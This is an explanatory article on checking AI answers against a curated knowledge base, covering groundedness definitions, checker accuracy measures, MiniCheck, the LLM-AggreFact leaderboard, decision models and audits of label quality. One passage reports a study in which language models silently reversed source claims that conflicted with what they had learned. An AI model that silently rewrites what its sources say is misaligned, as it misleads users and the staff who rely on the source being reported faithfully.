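# Checking AI answers against a curated knowledge base, and requiring human review of approved content

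## What it means for an answer to be supported by a knowledge base

Many organisations now use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions from their own documents. These documents form a curated knowledge base if the organisation selects them, maintains them and treats them as its authority for answers. The documents that have passed the organisation's required review are its approved content. A groundedness checker (or checker) is a program, usually also a language model, that checks whether a source document supports one claim from an answer. It cannot determine whether the document itself is trustworthy.

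Suppose an online shop's approved help article says, "Customers may return an item within 30 days of delivery for a full refund." If a model working from that article tells a customer she has 60 days, a checker should catch the mistake by comparing the answer with the article. But if the shop cut the period to 14 days last month and nobody edited the article, a model that answers "30 days" has still copied its source exactly. The checker passes the answer because the article supports it, and a customer who sends her parcel back on day 20 gets no refund.

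### From question to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a collection for relevant passages and giving them to a language model to answer from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. A retriever scored the passages against the question, and a generator wrote an answer from the question and the best-scoring passages. Replacing the collection with a newer one updated what the system could answer. This is much of the method's appeal for a shop, because editing an article should update the answers that draw on it.

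Answers do not always follow from the retrieved passages, because the generator also draws on what it learned in training. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that it gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. They reported this as a strength, which it is for a quiz, but it is a problem for an organization that wants every statement to come from its own articles. The retrieved passages may also be stale, irrelevant or incomplete, as *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) points out.

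With a checker in place, the shop's system runs through five steps.

1. The system searches the knowledge base and retrieves the refund article.
2. The model drafts an answer: "You have 60 days from delivery to return the item. We refund the full price to your card."
3. A program, usually another language model, splits the draft into claims: the period is 60 days; it runs from delivery; the refund covers the full price; the money goes to the customer's card.
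4. The checker compares each claim with the article.
5. The system shows the answer, blocks it or sends it back for rewriting.

In many designs, the checker has access only to the passages that the search retrieved. The system in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives its checker the question, the claim and those passages, and runs no new search. If the shop has a separate article on payment methods and the retriever missed it, the checker will mark the claim about the card as unsupported even though the knowledge base supports it. *SoK* (2026) describes an alternative in which the system searches again for each claim, then revises the draft and attaches citations. This roughly doubles the waiting time, and the system can cite an irrelevant passage for a claim because the format requires a citation. It also cannot repair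 a claim when the correct information is missing from the collection.

The draft above contains two supported claims and two unsupported ones, so the system needs a rule for mixed answers. One option is to score an answer by the share of its claims that the source supports. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of an answer about aspirin that scores 75% because the source supports three of its four claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses a stricter rule. For each claim, its program finds the strongest support anywhere in the source and subtracts the strongest contradiction. If the result for any claim is zero or below, the program flags the whole answer. The shop has good reason to prefer the strict rule, because an answer with nine sound claims and one wrong deadline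 would score 90% even though the customer acts on the deadline.

### What counts as a claim

A claim is a statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own against a source, so "We are happy to help" is not a claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets three requirements for splitting an answer into claims: each claim must follow from the answer, the claims together must cover everything checkable in it, and each must keep its meaning when it stands alone.

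It is hard to split an answer into claims that keep their meaning on their own. In one paper's example, John Smith supports government regulation during a podcast episode about electric vehicles. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of health care and reject a statement that was accurate in context. A shop's checker could make the same mistake if a splitter takes "returns close after 14 days" from a sentence about sale goods and leaves out that limit.

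It is also unclear how small a claim should be. A program can split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim about each state, but it could also extract "California exists". For that reason, Metropolitansky and Larson do not include smallness in their criteria. Their tool, Claimify, discards a sentence when the context does not settle its meaning, as with "They will update the policy next year". This keeps garbled claims from reaching the checker, but it leaves the sentence unchecked.

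### The test for support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition that many later checkers build on. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if the system provides the source passages with it and an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to the source, …" with the statement filled in. For example, a reader would reject "According to the help article, customers have 60 days" if the article didn't support that number.

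The test applies to what a sentence means in its conversation, so "he was 25 years old" is rewritten as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released" before anyone judges it. The test also applies at a stated time, since "you have until Friday" may be right on Monday and wrong a week later. When Rashkin and colleagues applied the definition, five people judged each text. They decided whether it was understandable before they saw the source, and then whether all of it followed from the source. A text failed if it had misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail.

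From here on, a claim is grounded, or supported, if a reader could conclude it from the given source alone, whether or not the claim is true.

Researchers had studied nearly the same relation for years under the name textual entailment. One text entails another if a person who reads the first would infer that the second is most likely true. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini set up a public competition on the task and described it in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). In their example, a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory entails that Peugeot manufactures cars. Entailment runs in one direction, so the fact that Peugeot manufactures cars does not entail that anyone visited the factory. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, contrasts textual entailment with linguists' stricter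 notion, under which the conclusion must hold in every situation where the text is true. The competition's guidelines accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain, and later editions explicitly allowed inferences to rely on common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive.

The two traditions differ in borderline cases. Rashkin and colleagues told their judges to assume nothing beyond the text, while the entailment guidelines allowed background knowledge, and the 2005 edition ignored tense. Both would let a reader infer that a parcel delivered on 1 March can be returned until 31 March, but two careful people might label "You have about a month" differently.

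A source can fail to support a claim either by contradicting it or by not providing enough evidence to settle it. In 2008 Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, asked entrants to distinguish these two cases. A report that falling food prices had lowered inflation contradicts "Food prices are on the increase". A report that a tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp leaves it unknown whether the four were scouts. Many checkers don't make this distinction. For example, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, use two labels, attributable and not attributable, and count contradictions as not attributable. *Peerify* (2026), which tests claims from peer reviews against the reviewed manuscript, instead adds a partial support label for claims that hold only with conditions the reviewer left out.

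Two labels, supported and unsupported, are enough to decide whether to block an answer, but rewriting it also requires separating claims the article contradicts from claims it doesn't cover. The article contradicts the answer's figure of 60 days, so the system should correct the number. It contains nothing about the customer's card, so the system should delete that claim or look for another article.

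### Support and truth

Agreement with a source and agreement with the world are separate properties, and the refund example can fill every combination.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "You have 30 days." The article gives 30 days, and that is the shop's policy. | "You have 30 days." The article gives 30 days, but the shop cut the period to 14 last month. |
| **Not grounded** | "The money goes to your card." The shop does this, but the article does not mention it. | "You have 60 days." The article gives 30 days, and that is the shop's policy. |

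A checker sorts claims by row. The customer cares about the column.

True but unsupported claims are common enough that the literature has several names for them. In Commey's aspirin example, the claim that the drug helps prevent heart attacks in some patients is correct, but the source does not contain it. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise calls a claim "ungrounded" while noting that it may be true. Blocking such claims withholds some useful information from the customer. The argument for blocking them is that she cannot verify them from the source, and that a model which fills gaps from memory will sometimes fill them wrongly. This argument is strongest where the documents are themselves the authoritative record, as a shop's refund terms are. For this reason, *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection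 in RAG* (2026) judges answers only against the retrieved text. If the claim about the card is worth making, somebody can add it to the article.

A false claim that accurately reflects its source is harder to deal with, because the definition of support deliberately leaves out whether the source is correct. Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes that stale sources and biased collections can pass their errors on to the answers. Definitions of "grounded" also differ. Commey counts an answer as "grounded but incorrect" if the source is wrong or if the model misread it, whereas under the "according to" test a misreading is not grounded. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, also sorts claims by origin and by correctness, using descriptions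 of city neighbourhoods. "Over 90 restaurants" is an error there because the supplied data list 79. But the data take precedence over the outside world in that scheme, so it has no category for a wrong count that the model repeats faithfully.

A claim can also be true even though the source contradicts it. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents, identical except that one version made a claim in line with what models have learned and the other made the opposite claim. They then had 22 versions of language models summarise the documents. Every model summarised the conflicting version less faithfully, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points when asked directly, and some summaries reversed the claim without warning. The gap nearly disappeared on subjective topics, where the models had not learned a confident answer. A particular shop's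 refund period is probably similar to those topics, but a medical knowledge base is not. If a model silently corrects an outdated dose, a checker that works properly will reject the correction, and the rewriting step may then restore the outdated dose.

### Two kinds of error

A checker can accept a claim that the source does not support, which would let the 60-day answer through. It can also reject a claim that the source does support, which would block a sound answer or send it to staff who find nothing wrong. Suppose the shop tests a checker on 50 claims that its staff have already labelled.

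| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Unsupported claims | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The checker is right on 43 of 50 claims, or 86%. That sounds good until one considers a program that accepts everything, which would score 80% on the same claims and catch no mistakes. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage by averaging the two success rates:

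balanced accuracy = (36/40 + 7/10) / 2 = (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80%

The program that accepts everything gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, and so does one that rejects everything.

Balanced accuracy gives both errors equal weight, which may not suit a shop that considers wrong promises worse than delays. It also hides how errors add up over an answer. If the checker accepts 90% of supported claims, its errors are independent, and one rejection blocks the whole answer, then an answer made of four supported claims passes only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Where unsupported claims are rare, most rejections can be false alarms even when balanced accuracy is fairly high. The PASCAL organisers made half of their test pairs entailments and cautioned that the results would not directly predict performance in a particular application.

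Some studies report other measures, such as the macro F1 used by Seo and colleagues. Macro F1 scores each label by combining the share of claims given that label that were labeled correctly with the share of claims that should have received it and did. It then averages the scores for the two labels. The shop's checker has a macro F1 of 79%, which is close to its balanced accuracy of 80% only by coincidence, because macro F1 changes with the mix of claims in the test and balanced accuracy does not.

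The cases that follow take up two questions. The first, raised by the 60-day answer, is how well a program can tell whether a source supports a claim. The second, raised by the 14-day policy that was never added to the article, is who decides what counts as a source and who has to read a text before it becomes one, particularly when a language model wrote it.

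## MiniCheck and its successors: checking one claim against one document

Early programs for checking model-written summaries used models trained to score textual entailment, but many source documents were too long for such a model to read at once. SummaC, released in 2022, cut the document into sentences or paragraphs, scored the claim against each piece and kept the highest score. This works when one passage settles the claim, but can fail when one passage states a rule and another limits it. If the shop's article allows returns within 30 days in its first paragraph and excludes sale goods in its fifth, the first paragraph on its own supports "You can return the sale coat within 30 days."

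QAFactEval, from the same year, picked a phrase from the claim, such as "60 days", generated a question with that answer ("How long does a customer have to return an item?"), answered the question from the document and compared the two answers. AlignScore (2023) went back to scoring a document in chunks, now of about 350 words, but it was trained on 4.7 million examples from entailment, question answering, fact verification and summarisation.

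Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) argued in *MiniCheck* that these checkers had two weaknesses. The checkers could miss one wrong detail in a claim that contained several facts, and they struggled when they had to combine several sentences to verify a claim. In one transcript, a speaker reports that airlines blame their failures on weather and labour problems, and another speaker accepts the weather excuse but not the labour one. The claim that experts reject both excuses is wrong about the weather, and a checker has to combine the two speakers' remarks to notice the error.

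### Training a small model on missing facts

Tang, Laban and Durrett responded by creating artificial training examples that a model could not label correctly by matching words. One example starts from a Wikipedia sentence about more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which had a capacity of 3,000. GPT-3.5 split the sentence into its separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model, wrote two sentences that established it only when read together. For the capacity, one sentence gave an earlier figure of 1,500 seats and the other mentioned a renovation that doubled it. GPT-4 then wrote a short article that included all these sentences but did not state the facts themselves, so a reader has to double 1,500 to confirm the capacity of 3,000.

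To get an unsupported example, the researchers removed one sentence and had GPT-4 write the article again. An article that mentions the 1,500 seats but not the doubling no longer supports a capacity of 3,000, though it still supports the claim about 5,000 people. GPT-4 then checked whether each rewritten article still supported the full claim, and the researchers discarded the 53% that did.

The researchers built a second set of examples from real news articles, because invented ones differ from the text a checker handles in use. GPT-4 summarised a section of an article in one sentence. The researchers then deleted the section's sentences one at a time and had GPT-4 label which facts in the summary still followed from the remaining text. The two methods yielded 14,000 examples, to which the researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from an older entailment collection. Three of the researchers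 labelled 80 of the examples by hand and settled their disagreements, and the automatic labels matched theirs about four times in five. Even so, the examples raised the best MiniCheck model's average balanced accuracy from 59.9% to 74.7%.

That model is small by current standards, with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It splits a long document at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 500 words, and a claim passes if any one chunk supports it. The method can therefore still miss support that is split between chunks. If the 1,500 seats and the renovation fall into different chunks, neither chunk supports the capacity. On roughly 13,000 test claims, Tang, Laban and Durrett measured 75.3% for GPT-4, 70.4% for AlignScore, 67.9% for the simpler version of SummaC and 66.5% for QAFactEval. The whole test cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 in computing time with MiniCheck.

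They also tested having a program split answers into claims. Splitting each sentence into smaller facts doubled GPT-4's bill to $212 but raised its average score by only 0.3 points, and it lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 points. One exception was news summaries several sentences long, where splitting raised GPT-4 from 66.7% to 70.1% and AlignScore from 52.4% to 65.6%. For the shop, this suggests checking an answer sentence by sentence and splitting further only when a sentence contains many facts.

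### The LLM-AggreFact test and the 2026 standings

Those scores come from LLM-AggreFact, a test that the same researchers assembled from existing collections of claims, documents and human labels. It covers summaries of news, interviews and council meetings, answers from chatbots and search engines, and Wikipedia sentences with the pages they cite. A claim with only partial support usually counts as unsupported. The test began with ten datasets, and its maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth, a large set of answers that models wrote from retrieved passages. The test now has 29,320 claims, about 22% of them unsupported.

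A system's score is its balanced accuracy on each dataset, averaged over the 11 with equal weight. RAGTruth supplies 16,371 claims and WiCE, the set of Wikipedia sentences, supplies 358, yet each counts for one eleventh. The news summaries in AggreFact-CNN include only 57 unsupported claims, so a changed verdict on one of them moves the overall score by 0.08 points:

100 / (57 × 2 × 11) ≈ 0.08

The leaders are now closer together than that. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) recorded the public standings on 15 November 2026 and used the same method to score their own system, also called GauntletScore.

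| System | Average | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.51 | 76.45 | 81.94 | 87.84 |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 79.45 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 78.7 | 65.5 | 87.1 | 89.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 78.5 | 63.9 | 82.7 | 89.2 |

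GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.47 to 80.53, so this test doesn't show whether it is better or worse than nimble-v4-max. Progress since 2024 looks modest on this measure. On the ten original datasets, nimble-v4-max averages about 78.4%, against 75.3% for GPT-4 and 74.7% for MiniCheck. Every system in the table scores close to 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, where guessing would score 50%. Errors in the human labels may account for some of the gap to 100%. The labels are also public, so any of these systems may have been trained on them.

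The LLM-AggreFact maintainers test systems with one fixed cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported". *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* advises users to explore adjusting the cut-off for their own data, but the rankings do not reflect such adjustments.

### Decision models

Every system in the table except GauntletScore is a decision model, which takes a claim, a document and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer. For the 60-day refund claim, it might return 0.04 for "supported" and 0.96 for "not supported". It writes no text, so it gives no explanation and there is no long output to pay for. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that Jev costs $0.042 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and that its output is free.

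*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a leading general-purpose model from OpenAI, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev averaged 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Checking a thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra, 187 times as much. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

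Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found a sharper contrast on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth. Perplexity's Decider, Jev and OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-6-sol scored within 0.2 points of one another. The Decider's calls cost 9 cents in total, compared with $10.97 for gpt-6-sol, and the two made opposite kinds of mistakes.

| Test | System | Unsupported accepted | Supported rejected | Balanced accuracy, all items pooled |
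|---|---|---|---|---|
| 495 claims (Do Rosario and Atef) | Jev | 23.2% | 18.2% | 79.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 14.1% | 26.6% | 79.6% |
| 2,675 answers (Liu and colleagues) | Perplexity's Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| | Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| | gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |

In both studies the general-purpose model is the stricter checker. Replacing it with a decision model that has the same score will save nearly all of the cost but let more wrong answers through.

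A model's place on the leaderboard also doesn't guarantee the same performance on a slightly different task. On LLM-AggreFact's RAGTruth claims, Clef scores 87.3% and Jev 87.0%. When Liu and colleagues had them judge whole RAGTruth answers instead of single claims, Clef scored 68.2% and Jev 82.5%. The wording of the question also differed between the two tests, so the drop may not be due to the longer text alone. The shop would need to test Clef on the shop's own answers before relying on it.

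### GauntletScore: three readers for one claim

GauntletScore checks each claim with several models, which its makers call readers. Readers A and B are commercial decision models, and Reader C is a slower, more expensive general-purpose model. Each reader comes from a different provider. A claim passes through five stages.

1. A fast model works out what kind of claim it is and what needs checking. "You have 30 days from delivery" contains a period and a starting point.
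2. The system puts each part to the readers as a closed question with a fixed set of answers.
3. It stores every answer in a ledger, along with the reader, the source and the strength of the answer.
4. A fixed rule combines the stored answers into odds that the claim holds. The claim holds only if its parts do.
5. A contradiction counts only if two readers report it. Reader C checks the claim unless A and B both find it supported with high confidence, and a weighted vote settles disagreements. The result is a verdict level such as "Confirmed" or "Probably true".

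The rule in stage 4 is Bayesian, meaning that each new piece of evidence multiplies the current odds. The odds start even, at 1 to 1. Suppose a reader's "supported" is four times as likely when a claim is supported as when it is not. Two such answers give

1 × 4 × 4 = 16

or odds of 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. Hobbs and Hinson keep their actual multipliers secret, so the fours are only an illustration. They cap each multiplier so that a single very confident reader cannot settle the matter, and they count evidence with a shared origin once. LLM-AggreFact supplies one text per claim, so it hardly tests that last provision.

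The two-reader condition protects sound claims from one reader's mistake. If Reader A wrongly takes "30 days once the parcel arrives" to contradict "30 days of delivery" and no other reader agrees, the objection has no effect. The claim still doesn't pass automatically, because the test counted only "Confirmed" as supported, and a claim with weak support falls short of that even when no reader contradicts it.

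This helps explain why GauntletScore was stricter than Readers A and B. Averaged over the 11 datasets, it kept 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. Reader A alone kept 89.1% and caught 66.6%, and Reader B was almost identical. If the shop's model produced 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, then at these rates GauntletScore would catch about 11 more unsupported claims than Reader A but also reject about 65 more supported ones.

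On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore scored 80.0% and Reader C alone scored 79.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Reader C alone caught slightly more unsupported claims (79.5% against 77.5%) and accepted slightly fewer supported ones (79.7% against 82.5%). Since the system consulted Reader C on about four claims in five anyway, the panel seems to have added little to the accuracy of its strongest member, though it did record how it reached each verdict. Hobbs and Hinson redacted the cost of the run, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra readers added to it.

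The biggest gain came on AggreFact-CNN, where a checker compares a full news article with a summary several sentences long. GauntletScore scored 76.45%, more than six points above the next best published score. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while Reader A caught 21. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 summaries that Reader A did not, and in eight of them the difference came from reading the summary sentence by sentence and isolating one wrong detail. In earlier results, GPT-4 and AlignScore also gained on this dataset when they checked smaller pieces, so much of the improvement may come from the splitting, which needs no panel. Because there are only 57 unsupported summaries, the 95% interval for GauntletScore's result is wide, from 69.8% to 83.0%.

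The same strictness hurt performance on WiCE. GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported Wikipedia sentences, while Reader A accepted 88%. This left GauntletScore 3.9 points behind Reader A and below all the leading published systems. In a sample of its errors, sorted by AI agents rather than people, GauntletScore had often rejected a fair paraphrase or failed to confirm a claim because the source lacked a trivial detail. A help desk whose answers freely reword its articles should expect a checker this strict to reject some supported answers.

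Hobbs and Hinson founded Genstrata, the company that sells GauntletScore, and they keep its code, prompts and choice of readers private, so outsiders can't rerun the system. They did guard against some forms of favourable reporting by freezing the system before the test, running every claim once, and releasing all 29,320 verdicts so that others can recompute the score.

### Cheaper panels and escalation

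Other designs combine checkers mainly to save money. RAIM, by Onofri and Di Pietro (2026), uses ten small open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. It weights each model's verdict using a statistical formula fitted to labelled examples, whereas GauntletScore fixes its weights in advance. According to Hobbs and Hinson's summary of the results, RAIM scored about 2.9 points below a leading general-purpose model over eight tests, at about one sixty-fourth of the price.

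Escalation calls the expensive model only when the cheap model's result is uncertain. Do Rosario and Atef simulated this with Jev and Astra, accepting Jev's verdict when its probability was close to 0 or 1 and otherwise using Astra's. The combination scored 74.1%, about the same accuracy as Astra alone, and cost $2.92 per thousand claims, about a third of Astra's price. It still let through 19.2% of unsupported claims, because it kept Jev's wrong verdicts when their probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

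They then escalated the same share of claims at random instead of using Jev's confidence. This did just as well, for $2.81, so the saving came from calling Astra less often. Jev's confidence does carry some information about its own errors, but not enough to measurably improve on random selection in a sample of this size.

Combining checkers helps only when one is right where another is wrong. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same overlap when models graded essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against written criteria, which is a different task from checking sources. When Jev was confidently wrong, general-purpose models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*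 (2025) reports that none of three ensembles beat the best single model.

Liu and colleagues give the best opposing evidence. They chained three decision models, starting with the most accurate and passing its least confident cases to the next. On three of their five kinds of error, the chain beat the best single decision model by 1.9 to 3.3 points. But they chose the share of cases to pass on using the same items they scored, which inflates the result. Do Rosario and Atef found that tuning on the test items would have raised the reported score in their own experiment by 1.7 points.

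### Exact rules for numbers and identifiers

Some checks need no model. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, built a checker for a system in which ordinary software picks the best credit cards for a household and a language model explains the choice. The model must submit each claim with a list of the evidence, names and numbers it used. VerityGate applies four rules to these lists:

- every evidence identifier must exist in the software's output;
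- every name must be on the list of permitted names;
- every number must match a permitted number character for character;
- the evidence must be of the right type, so that a claim about an annual fee, for example, cites the fee calculation.

The same input always gets the same verdict, and a failed claim comes back with the exact reason. Before any correction, 80.3% of the claims from GPT-4o mini, a small model, and 47.9% of those from Anthropic's larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at least one rule. Most failures broke the fourth rule, which a true sentence can break by citing the wrong kind of evidence, so these percentages are not rates of false statements. The number rule also rejects "2400.0" where the software wrote "2400.00".

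VerityGate can also make the opposite mistake, because it checks the lists and not the sentences. If the model mentions a figure in its prose but leaves it off the list, no rule applies to that figure. A permitted number can also be used for the wrong thing. If "30" is on the shop's list because of the return period, "We charge a 30% restocking fee" would pass the number rule.

GauntletScore includes a looser rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In the full test, it rejected 107 supported claims (about 0.5% of all supported claims) and caught 29 unsupported ones (about 0.4% of all unsupported claims), which is close to no net benefit. Exact rules look more promising where the organisation controls the format, as with order numbers, product codes and prices copied from a database.

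### From verdict to action

After a decision model or a classifier like Vectara's has judged a claim, the product can block the answer, show it to the customer with the doubtful claims flagged, have the answering model rewrite it, or decline to answer and pass the question to staff.

Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, ties the choice to a score. The method is meant for reports on computer failures, and its author works at Oracle. A model sorts the claims in a report into four groups: grounded (G), unsupported (U), contradicted (X) and complementary (K), the last being valid points that add another perspective. Claims resting on direct observation weigh more than inferences. With each letter standing for the total weight of its group,

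score = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how heavily contradictions count. At 0.80 or above, the report goes out. From 0.65 up to 0.80, the system rewrites the text from the same evidence. Below 0.65, it makes a new plan and gathers evidence again, which typically costs ten to a hundred times as much as a rewrite. The model may also abstain from scoring. The number of new attempts is limited, and a report that never reaches the threshold goes out marked as degraded.

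The shop's draft about refunds had two supported claims, one contradicted claim (60 days) and one unsupported claim (the card). With equal weights and ρ at 0.5, it scores 2 / 3.5, or 0.57, so the system would search again and might find the article on payment methods. But an answer with nine supported claims and one wrong deadline still scores high, as it would under a plain share of supported claims. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, a contradicted claim never counts for more than an unsupported one. The shop would need a separate rule to block any answer with a contradicted deadline or price.

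Rewriting failed claims helps only to a limited extent. Gupta sent them back to the model once with the reasons for rejection, and the share of claims passing rose from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o mini and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number of passing claims per Sonnet explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67, so its rate improved partly because it made fewer claims. A second attempt brought no clear gain. VerityGate then deletes whatever still fails and shows the rest. Deletion is risky when the deleted sentence contains an exception. If "Sale goods are excluded" fails for a minor reason, the customer sees a 30-day promise that appears to cover everything.

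Flagging keeps the whole answer visible but uses up the reader's attention. Hobbs and Hinson point out that false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. A flag is more helpful with the relevant passage attached, which GauntletScore's reports include in normal use. A decision model supplies only a number, so an employee has to find the disputed sentence herself.

That number can, however, set the line between answering and declining. Let p be the probability that the source supports a claim, W the cost of showing an unsupported claim and D the cost of withholding a supported one. Showing the claim is the better bet when (1 − p) × W is less than p × D, which means when

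p > W / (W + D)

If a wrong promise about refunds costs the shop 19 times as much as a delay, the threshold is 0.95. This calculation assumes accurate probabilities, and Jev's are only roughly accurate. Of the claims it gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported, and it was wrong on ten claims that it scored with complete certainty.

Even so, a strict threshold makes Jev much safer. At the strictest setting Do Rosario and Atef tried, Jev classified 35% of the claims and accepted 2.1% of the unsupported claims in that group, down from 23.2% when it classified every claim. The other 65% of claims would go to a more expensive model or to the shop's staff.

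## Audits of the checkers and of the data used to test them

The error rates in the previous section depend on labels that people assigned by hand. If an annotator marked a supported claim as unsupported, a checker that correctly accepts the claim is scored as wrong. Such labeling errors matter little when one checker is far better than another, but the leaders on LLM-AggreFact are within about one point of each other.

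### Rereading 344 doubtful examples

For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo and colleagues drew examples from 14 public datasets. Eleven make up LLM-AggreFact, and the others are SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that take several Wikipedia articles to verify) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other complex documents). They first used a language model to remove statements too vague to check on their own, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." These were about 42% of the examples. They removed another 3% that copied their document almost word for word. The remaining 1,749 examples had the two labels in roughly equal numbers.

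The researchers then used models to find the labels most likely to be wrong.

1. Four large models judged every example and explained their verdicts. On about 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Another model graded those explanations. It asked whether each one covered the whole claim, led to the stated verdict and took only sound steps. An example stayed in only if the explanation passed on all three points, which left 344.
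3. Two of the paper's authors read each of the 344, at about four minutes per example. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the example was debatable.

Of the 344 examples that were reread, 117 had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous. In the other 68, the model had made a mistake. The mislabeled and ambiguous examples made up about 16% of all 1,749, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples. Nobody reread the other 1,405, so any mistake that the annotators and all the models shared remains in the data.

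The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 examples. These were the hardest fifth of the collection, so agreement on ordinary claims should be higher. The readers reviewed their disagreements to correct mistakes, but nearly half of the examples still ended up as ambiguous.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share of the 159 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document leaves something out | 37.7% | The document describes a fashion photographer named Richardson. The claim calls him Terry Richardson. |
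| Linguistic: the wording has more than one reading | 29.6% | A betting company said that an offensive tweet was a joke and that it meant no offence. The claim is that the company apologised. |
| Knowledge: the reader needs an outside fact | 20.1% | The claim follows only if "United" and "the Red Devils" are the same football club. |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on rounding | 10.1% | The document gives the average weight of American men as 197.9 pounds. The claim is "around 198 pounds." |

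The remaining 2.5% fit none of the four. Seo and colleagues suspect that such cases were labeled differently across the datasets. If so, no single policy can match all the labels. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

A shop can decide whether "about a month" is an acceptable way to say 30 days, and then show the checker examples of its decisions. Seo and colleagues put nine worked examples in the prompt, which improved 11 of the 12 general-purpose models they tested. The macro F1 of o1, for example, rose from 85.4% to 88.7%.

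### How the rankings moved

Correcting the 117 labels and removing the 159 ambiguous examples raised every system's score, but by different amounts. The table gives macro F1 scores, measured without worked examples, for the top six of the nine systems that Seo and colleagues ranked.

| System | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
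| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6th) | 81.2 (6th) |

After the labels were corrected, MiniCheck went from 3.7 points ahead of R1-Llama to half a point behind it, and from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 behind. A one-point gap on uncorrected labels is therefore weak evidence that one checker is better than another, even when there are enough claims to rule out chance. Correcting the labels may change the gaps between the current leaders less if they fail on the same claims.

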